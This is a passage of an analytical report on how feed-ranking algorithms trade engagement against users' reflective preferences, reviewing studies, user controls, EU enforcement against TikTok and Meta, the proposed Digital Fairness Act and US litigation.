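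They first ran two surveys through CSDN, a large Chinese community for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Some 94% of respondents had hesitated over a recommendation. 59% said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time when they spent a long time on something and then found they weren't interested, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening. The questions were rather leading, since they described a waste of time and then asked whether people minded. The respondents were also unusually technical. So the surveys are good evidence that the experience is common, but weak evidence of how many people would leave.

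The live test took place on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of active users. Its ranking model had previously learned from every click as a positive example. The researchers now counted a click as positive only if the viewer watched a larger share of the video than she usually did. They handled the remaining clicks in two ways:

- In one pair of trials, the model treated them as if the user had not clicked at all.
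- In the other pair, it treated them as weak positives, which counted for less the further she fell below her usual share.

If a woman usually watches 60% of a video but gives up on one after 20%, the first version labels her as not interested in it. The second version still counts her click as interest, but at perhaps a third of the usual weight. Neither version needs a survey or a new button, so the change takes almost no extra work.

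Each trial had 80,000 users and lasted seven days. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.67% in one trial and 0.36% in the other. These gains are small, but Zou and colleagues compare them with gains of about 0.06% and 0.65% from two other retention projects on different platforms. Viewing time fell, so a team that judged the change only by viewing time would have rejected it. The researchers think that people were wasting less time on videos they didn't want, and the rise in return visits makes this more plausible than the alternative, that the service had become dull.

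The new rule favours short videos because it uses the share of a video that someone watches, and creators could exploit this. If a viewer who usually watches 60% of a video sees 50 seconds of a one-minute clip, she has watched 83%, so the clip counts as a success. If she watches 20 minutes of an hour-long documentary and learns what she wanted to know, the documentary counts as a disappointment. YouTube's 2012 target avoided this bias by counting minutes across the whole session. A platform could reduce the problem by comparing each video with others of similar length, but it would still mistake a satisfied viewer who leaves early for a disappointed one.

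### Learning from return visits

Return visits can also be training data for a recommender, an approach researchers at Meta propose in *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024). They start from the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a platform can't tell from the length of a session whether system 1 or system 2 kept the user there. They argue that the decision to come back days later is more likely to come from system 2.

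In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which a user visits. Moreish content raises it sharply for a short time, and valuable content raises it less but for longer. The visit rate at any moment is

$$\text{base rate} + \sum_{\text{past sessions}} \left( a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1 s} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2 s} \right)$$

where s is the time since the session. The number a₁ is how many extra visits the session's moreishness will directly cause on average, and a₂ is how many its value will cause. The numbers b₁ and b₂ set how quickly the two effects fade, and the model assumes that b₁ is larger.

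Suppose two sessions each cause half an extra visit on average. In the first, moreishness accounts for 0.4 and value for 0.1, and in the second these are reversed. With time in days, and b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1 as in most of the researchers' simulations, the extra visits per day are as follows.

| Time since the session | Mostly moreish session | Mostly valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.70 | 0.80 |
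| Half a day | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A platform that counted return visits would rate the two sessions equally, but the timing of those visits distinguishes them. Given a record of what each session contained and when the user came back, a computer can search for the preferences that best explain the pattern. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this search will find the right preferences with enough data. The platform can then rank items by estimated value alone.

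The method may need a great deal of data. The researchers tested it only on simulated users, and one set of tests used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people with similar behaviour, which would help but make the estimates less personal. Their proof also requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, whereas real feeds often take recent activity into account.

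In the simulations, ranking by estimated value achieved the highest value possible. Ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness, which stood in for engagement, delivered about half as much value once value and moreishness conflicted even slightly. These results confirm that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they can't show that people do behave that way. Agarwal and colleagues do cite other research in which users who got more value were more likely to stay.

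Habit is the greatest danger to the method, because a compulsive habit also brings people back for a long time. In the simulations, the system can't separate moreishness from value when both fade at the same rate. The researchers say they don't model long-term addiction, so the method could mistake compulsion for value in the users whose engagement is the worst guide to what they want. Platforms can also produce return visits directly, for instance by sending notifications or rewarding daily use. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if managers judged a feed only by its number of daily users, moreish content could be one way to raise that number.

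### Five other feeds on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feed rankings meant to be better for society from September 2024 to February 2025. They recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit and asked them to install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened one of these sites on a computer, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. About 2,700 people kept their usual feeds, and each of the others got one of five alternative rankings.

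| Feed | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which people depart from their side's usual views | Not significant |
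| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics the user followed, from 95 credible sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Together, the five feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points, which would undo about two and a half years of its average growth in the United States. The result is statistically fragile because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the feeds had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still pass the usual significance test about 40% of the time. But all five feeds reduced polarisation, and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*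 reports a similar effect of 2.1 points from a ten-day experiment.

The results for engagement are more surprising. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's own ranking already maximised viewing time, five rankings built for other purposes should not have increased it on average. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform does not necessarily have to give up engagement to become better for society. However, the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones, so some of these changes may reflect participants shifting time between the two devices.

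Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of this drop. Both added posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, which may have displaced things they wanted to see. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant fall in reported experience.

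The researchers designed these feeds around their own idea of a good feed, which overlaps only partly with what users would choose on reflection. Participants agreed to join the study but didn't choose their feed or know which one they had. A platform that introduced Add News for everyone would therefore face the same questions Facebook faced over Click-Gap. It could argue that less hostility benefits other people as well as the user, but it could hardly claim to be following users' wishes if they liked the result less. Ranking by survey answers, as in the timeline that Milli, Carroll and colleagues built on Twitter, is easier to defend as following users' wishes, but it didn't improve readers' feelings towards the other party.

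### Buttons, instructions and a choice of feed

Letting people adjust the feed themselves is a more direct way to respect their wishes. The most common tool is a button for rejecting a post. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Meta included a "Not Interested" button in its October 2025 update of Reels, and X has a similar one. In the surveys by Zou and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they tell shopping sites when a recommendation doesn't interest them, and 63% said the same of sites with videos and other content.

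Those figures almost certainly overstate how often people press such buttons. They come from a technical audience choosing from a list of things they might do, and someone who has pressed a button only twice can truthfully say she uses it. X's ranking formula suggests that people rarely press them, since it gives "not interested" a very large weight partly to correct for how seldom it is used.

Pressing a button to reject a post affects the feed only as much as it changes the system's predictions. Suppose it raises the predicted chance that a user will reject similar posts from 0.1% to 1%. With X's August 2026 weight of −43, each of those posts would lose about 0.39 points, almost as much as a click predicted with certainty would add. If the prediction hardly changes, the large weight makes little difference. Meta said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that pressing "Show Less"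 lowers a reel's ranking score only temporarily. That default is sensible for someone who is tired of football this week, but poor for a woman recovering from an eating disorder, who would have to keep rejecting weight-loss videos for as long as they hold her attention.

*The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which simply having controls made people more satisfied, whether or not the controls did anything. A platform could therefore win goodwill with a button that has no effect. To check whether a button works, outsiders need to compare what a feed shows before and after someone uses it.

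Schnabel and colleagues studied a way for users to make that comparison themselves. They built a news site with 684 articles and asked people to compile a reading list in a limited time, with a panel of personal recommendations beside the articles. In one version, hovering over the "like" button previewed which recommendations a like would add or remove. Other versions updated the panel right after a like, after three likes or not at all. People preferred the preview, found the system more transparent with it and were more selective about what they liked. This could make likes better evidence of reflective preferences, because someone who can see the consequences of a like is less likely to give one out of politeness. However, the participants had a specific task, and people scrolling to relax may ignore a preview.

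#### Telling the feed what to do

The drawback of all these buttons is that they make work for the user. She must judge posts one at a time, often while tired or absorbed, to correct a system that collects evidence that contradicts her wishes every time she pauses. In Shirali's model, a button that takes little effort to use greatly reduces the foresight she needs to steer the system, but she still has to press it consistently.

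*CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting users control recommenders with instructions in ordinary language. This would take less effort than giving feedback on each post, because one instruction covers many posts. A user could write, "I'm trying to read less celebrity gossip, even though I click on it." This states a second-order desire, which no pattern of clicks can express. A language model could estimate how well each post fits the request, and the recommender could add that estimate to the post's score as another weighted term.

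The platform would still choose how much weight a user's request gets. In the city-budget example, the teasing headline led the sober one by 0.40 to 0.10. If a user asks for no teasing headlines, and the sober article scores 1 for fitting her request while the teasing one scores 0, her request changes their order only if its weight is above 0.3. A user who sees no change can't tell whether the system misunderstood her request or gave it too little weight. She might also forget the request and later wonder why a subject has vanished, so she needs to be able to see and change what she has asked for.

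Choosing between whole rankings takes even less effort. Bluesky already lets outsiders write feeds for others, and the browser extensions in the X and Prosocial Ranking Challenge experiments show that outsiders can reorder a feed without the platform's help, at least on a computer. This addresses the complaint that the company alone decides what the ranking is for, but it helps only if one of the options is better than ranking by engagement. A chronological feed gives the user more control over the order, but she has to sort through every post from her most talkative contacts.

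#### Pauses and limits

Pauses and time limits give the user a chance to stop without changing the ranking. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user facing very moreish content (p = 0.9) goes through nine unwanted items on average. If a prompt interrupts her after one item in twenty and returns the decision to system 2, the average falls to about six by the model's formula. Interrupting her after one item in five reduces it to fewer than three, and leaves her about 2.4 units better off after the session instead of 4 units worse off. These figures assume that she stops to think each time. If she learns to dismiss the prompt without reading it, system 1 stays in control.

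A limit that a user sets beforehand is more likely to express her reflective preference, because she chooses it before the feed starts to influence her. How well it holds depends on how easily she can override it. Someone who sets a half-hour limit and exceeds it every night needs a lock that he can't open immediately, but a reminder is enough for someone who only loses track of time.

Platforms may also have a commercial reason to offer breaks. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines during extended use, so a system that never lets them rest can lose engagement in the long run. But a system that maximises long-term engagement will suggest a break when the break is likely to bring the user back. That objective doesn't reward telling users when they would be better off closing the app for good.

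## What regulators and courts require

Platforms probably won't give users help that reduces engagement unless lawmakers or courts require it. They began to require it in 2026, though more often to protect health or children than to protect autonomy.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of a ranking

The main European law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since 2024. It doesn't forbid engagement-based ranking, but four of its duties affect the practice.

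| Duty | Who must comply | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| State the main parameters of the ranking and any options for changing them (Article 27) | Online platforms, except small firms | Autonomy |
| Offer at least one version of the feed without profiling (Article 38) | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Autonomy |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | The same very large platforms | Health, children and public goods such as fair elections |
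| Keep minors' privacy, safety and security at a high level (Article 28) | Online platforms open to minors, except small firms | Children |

The duty to disclose partly addresses hidden influence. A platform must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in its ranking and why. A user might learn that viewing time counts for more than likes, but she couldn't find out why she was shown a particular weight-loss video, because the duty covers the system in general and not each recommendation.

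Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A chronological feed meets the requirement for a version without profiling, but so does a feed of whatever is most popular in the user's country. The popularity feed still ranks posts by engagement, using everyone's instead of the user's own, and in the model of Germano and colleagues popularity ranking can draw readers towards the extremes. A feed that predicted which posts a user would call worth their time would almost certainly count as profiling, so the Act lets people opt out of personalised ranking but doesn't entitle them to a better form of it.

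The Commission has given more detailed guidance on children. In July 2025 it published more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28, covering measures from private accounts by default to changes in recommender systems (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see than on what they watch.

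Enforcement in 2026 has relied mainly on the risk duty. Very large platforms must assess at least once a year how their design, including their recommender systems, could harm people's physical and mental well-being, among other things, and must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. To find a breach, the Commission must therefore show that the company assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, but it need not prove that the app made any particular person ill. The Act does not list autonomy by name as a risk, so a regulator who thinks a feed undermines users' autonomy has to argue mainly from health, children's interests or fundamental rights.

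### The findings on addictive design

Regulators use "addictive design" for features such as infinite scroll and autoplay that encourage compulsive use. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced the year's first finding in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. It covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system. The Commission thought that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users, including minors and vulnerable adults. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*, the Commission reasoned that the features put users into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. This is similar to Kleinberg and colleagues' account, in which system 1 carries on without system 2 having a chance to decide.

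TikTok already had screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission judged the first ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and the second because parents need extra time and skill to set them up, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, a report from a British society for technology lawyers. The objection to the screen-time tools is sound if people dismiss the prompts without thinking. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s addictive design breaches* lists what the Commission wanted instead:

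- disabling or limiting addictive features over time;
- screen-time breaks that work, including at night; and
- changes to the recommender system.

TikTok called the DSA findings on addictive design "categorically false" and planned to challenge them (Daher, 2026).

On 10 July, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (Moon, 2026) reported an EU finding against Meta. This finding was also preliminary, so the headline's claim of illegality was premature. According to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*, it concerned the same kinds of feature: infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

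A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's allegations, and the company can respond. The Commission then consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, before it can issue a decision of non-compliance, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Coverage in November 2026 mentioned no final decision or fine in either case.

Both findings mainly protect health, especially children's. They also protect autonomy when a feature keeps people watching against their wishes. For example, someone might plan to watch for half an hour and go over it every night. The findings don't help people who spend little time on a feed but are still influenced by it.

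### TikTok's feed and the weight of viewing time

The finding most directly relevant to the engagement–value gap came on 6 November, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It comes from the same investigation, opened in February 2024, as the February finding, but deals more with what the feed shows than how the app presents it. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image.

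According to SCL, the Commission criticised two of TikTok's safeguards. It said the measures for diversifying recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. It also said that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something.

In this report's terms, the Commission accuses TikTok of letting revealed preference overrule stated preference. A formula could do this even with a large penalty for rejected videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed adds 0.05 points for each predicted second of viewing and subtracts 10 times the predicted chance that the user will press "not interested". For the woman recovering from an eating disorder, the model predicts 40 seconds on a weight-loss video and 12 on a cookery video, with a 1% chance of rejection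 for each. The weight-loss video scores 1.9 and the cookery video 0.5. She then rejects several weight-loss videos, and the predicted chance that she will reject the next one rises to 10%. Its score falls to 1.0, which is still double that of the cookery video, so the feed continues to rank it higher.

The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. In the example, removing viewing time would rank the cookery video (−0.1) above the weight-loss video (−1.0). Raising the penalty from 10 to 16 would also reverse the order, while keeping viewing time in the formula. If the fault is that viewing time outweighs what users say, a different weighting could correct it.

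There is still a good case for removing viewing time as a signal altogether. People choose whether to like a video but often can't help looking at it, so viewing time is the signal they control least. A regulator can also check more easily whether a company uses a signal than whether the company weights it properly, especially as the right weight changes whenever the models do.

A ban on using viewing time could have considerable drawbacks. Many people never press "like" or "not interested", and viewing time is most of what a platform knows about them. Without it, a feed would have to rely on likes, comments and shares, which can reward provocation, or on the habits of more active users. YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 because clicks rewarded videos that people abandoned. TikTok might also switch to a close substitute, such as the share of a video watched or the number of replays, so the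 ban would have to cover those as well. A narrower rule would let the platform treat short viewing as a sign of disappointment, much as Zou and colleagues did in their live test, but forbid it to treat long viewing as a sign that users want more of a subject they have rejected.

In a statement to Reuters, quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission's public summary doesn't include the weights or the results of any before-and-after test of the controls, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

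It is also uncertain how many people the feed leads into such loops, and audits with scripted accounts can't measure this. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a statement carried by Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* that every scroll or like brings more of the same and leads users down rabbit holes. Her claim goes further than the evidence described in public. The Commission can make a more modest legal case, since TikTok's duty is to assess and reduce a risk.

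The Commission again says it aims to protect mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. But this finding does more for autonomy than the other two, because the remedy would give more weight to what people say they want than to what they do by reflex. It would help adults as well as children, and nobody would have to decide which videos are good for them.

### A right to switch features off

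On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would extend control over addictive features well beyond the largest platforms. The Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents the act as a measure against unfair commercial practices online. The act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

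Addictive design comes under Article 17. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the article applies to digital products that are designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that foreseeably do so. Users must get accessible and effective controls for disabling the relevant features, one by one or all together. The features include:

- autoplay and other ways of continuing without a pause;
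- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity;
- rewards or penalties that encourage frequent use, such as streaks; and
- simulated relationships that encourage people to keep using the product.

*EU vill minska mobilberoendet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, explains the reasoning behind the first item, which is that an endless feed, unlike a printed newspaper, has no last page. Autoplay also means that the user has to act to stop rather than to continue.

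A breach would be unfair in itself. An authority would no longer have to show that the practice was likely to distort an average consumer's decision, as National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* points out. Another clause would settle whether consumer law, which protects people when they make a "transactional decision", covers the use of free services such as most feeds. The term once suggested a purchase, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal expressly counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. Scrolling for another hour would therefore count, even though the user pays nothing.

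The proposal doesn't define when use becomes compulsive or excessive, so the threshold is vague. National Law Review suggests that a company's own data may resolve this, since a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable. This argument is persuasive about increased use but much less so about compulsive use, since a company could also increase viewing time by offering better documentaries. To show compulsion, an authority would need further evidence, such as users repeatedly exceeding limits they have set for themselves.

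The list of features also has a large gap, because the published accounts of Article 17 do not include personalised ranking among the things users could switch off. In February the Commission had counted TikTok's personalised recommender among its addictive features. National Law Review says that the transparency of recommender systems remains a matter for the DSA. During the consultation the Commission had raised the possibility of letting consumers choose the criteria for their recommendations, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. A user who turned off autoplay under the new law might therefore still be offered only videos chosen to hold their attention.

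The right to switch features off mainly protects adults' autonomy, and indirectly their health. It suits a retired man who enjoys chess videos, because he can leave every feature on. It may also help someone who wants to stop watching but can do so only if the next video doesn't start until she presses a button. It may be too weak for a man who overruns his limit each night, unless he can make the setting hard to reverse at midnight.

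In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue for going further because business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative and addictive design, which can systematically undermine autonomy and well-being. They are probably right about the incentives, but the engagement–value gap can arise without them.

The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text before the proposal becomes law, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission would gain the power to impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a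 year, including the value of lost time. That total also covers harms such as subscription traps and misleading prices, so it gives little indication of how much a switch for autoplay would help.

### Opt-out or off by default

The most disputed part of the proposal lets companies leave the features on until a user turns them off. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, says the aim is to give consumers more choice and control. Several members of the European Parliament quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* think the burden should fall on companies instead of users. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, objects that the Commission is relying on personal choice to correct designs intended to undermine that choice. Her group wants addictive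 features to stay off until the user expressly agrees to them, and non-personalised recommendations to be the default.

Months earlier, the digital-rights network EDRi had asked, in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), for features to be off by default. This was also among the measures under consideration in early 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Large technology companies lobbied against the proposal in between, though the order of events doesn't show that lobbying caused the change. The think tank CERRE also pressed for moderation, saying in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) that the Act had to balance consumer protection against competitiveness and the needs of the single market.

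Users can turn autoplay on or off whatever the default is, so the default matters only for those who never change the setting. Suppose that, on reflection, 70% of users would prefer not to have autoplay and 30% would want it, and that one in ten of each group ever changes a setting. If autoplay is on by default, 63% of all users are left with a feature they would reject on reflection, while if it is off, 27% are left without one they would want. If the preferences were reversed, off by default would be the worse rule. The right default therefore depends on what people would choose on reflection, and advocates on each side tend to take the answer for granted.

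Even without that figure, there are two reasons to favour off by default. First, it gives better evidence of what users want, because a person who turns autoplay on has made at least a small deliberate choice, whereas a person who leaves it on may never have considered the matter. Second, companies that want people to use autoplay would make an "on" switch easy to find, but might well bury an "off" switch deep in the menus, despite the requirement that it be accessible. The risk of off by default is that a platform could ask for permission to autoplay every time someone opens the app, until they agree just to stop being asked. A simpler answer would be to ask each user once, with neither choice selected in advance.

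An off-by-default setting could hardly be paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because anyone can change it with one tap, so it doesn't interfere much with liberty. *Europe protects children online. Who protects everyone else?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, recommends an outright ban on autoplay and infinite scroll for adults, and the charge of paternalism would have more force against that. A ban would take the endless stream of chess videos away from a man who understands his habit and is content with it.

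The article compares adults' position with the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. The Act would require parental accounts for 13- to 15-year-olds and safety by design for older teenagers, and it would make high-risk providers show that their services are safe for children. The author asks why adults should get less protection from the same features. One answer is that parents and the state may properly make some decisions for a child that they may not make for an adult, such as whether to wear a coat in freezing weather. This justifies stricter limits for children, but it doesn't justify giving adults a switch they can't find, since an easy switch restricts nobody. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, so the choices made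 in them may shape later laws.

### A verdict and a settlement in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the DSA, and much of the pressure there comes through the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case about design that keeps young users on their platforms. Dagens PS reports that the claimant, called Kaley in court, is now 20 and began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury voted ten to two, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil case, and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta is to pay 70%. Both companies said they would appeal.

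Claims of this kind focus on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A claimant who says a particular video harmed her will usually lose for that reason. She has a better chance if she argues that the company carelessly built a product that would keep a child watching regardless of what the videos contained. Design and content are hard to separate in practice, because an endless feed of dull videos would not keep anyone watching, and a company can argue that the content caused the harm.

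Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care and an injury that results from it. The verdict therefore protects health, in this case that of someone who was a child when she started. It gives no remedy to an adult who has lost two hours a night without becoming ill, or to someone whose tastes a feed has changed without their noticing. One jury's decision also doesn't bind other courts. Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The larger risk to the company is that many similar claims could follow and other juries might agree.

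A settlement may change the apps sooner. In August 2026 Meta agreed with 29 states to limit teenagers by default to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Dagens PS. Unlike the arrangement in the Digital Fairness Act, this protection is on from the start. It limits how long teenagers use the apps but doesn't change the ranking, so a teenager could still spend the whole two hours on videos she would rather not see.

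### The free-speech objection

California has gone further, with a law that bars social media companies from giving users under 16 access to potentially "addictive features". Engadget reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued the state over the law in early November 2026, and the dispute is at an early stage. Such laws face challenges under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech.

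The companies' best argument comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much like a newspaper editor. If so, a state that forbids a certain kind of feed is interfering with editing. Young people also have their own right to receive speech. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law banning the sale of violent video games to minors, although the state had said it was protecting children.

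The reply starts with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", which the *Moody* majority expressly left undecided. An editor puts a story on the front page because she thinks readers ought to see it. A system that ranks stories by predicted clicks and viewing time would promote the opposite story just as readily if people lingered on it, so it is hard to say what message the ranking expresses. Supporters of such laws add that a rule about autoplay or night-time notifications concerns how a product delivers speech and leaves everyone free to say and find what they like. American courts generally judge such rules less strictly than rules about content.

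The reply works best against a feed that only maximises engagement, but real feeds also reflect judgements about what people should see. Facebook demotes clickbait, for example, and X penalises posts it predicts will violate its rules. In September 2025 a federal appeals court considered an earlier Californian law on personalised feeds for minors. It blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on minors' posts by default, but declined to block most of the law, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works. Courts may therefore have to examine each company's ranking weights to decide whether the First Amendment protects its feed.

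The editorial argument is also in tension with the usual defence of engagement-based ranking, which is that the platform only gives people what they want. A company can make both arguments, since an editor may choose to please her readers, but if it claims the ranking as its own speech, it can't so easily disclaim responsibility for what the ranking promotes. Oddly, a platform that reformed its ranking by replacing predicted clicks with its own view of what is worthwhile would have a stronger claim to protection from regulation than one that simply followed its users' reflexes, because it would be acting more like an editor.
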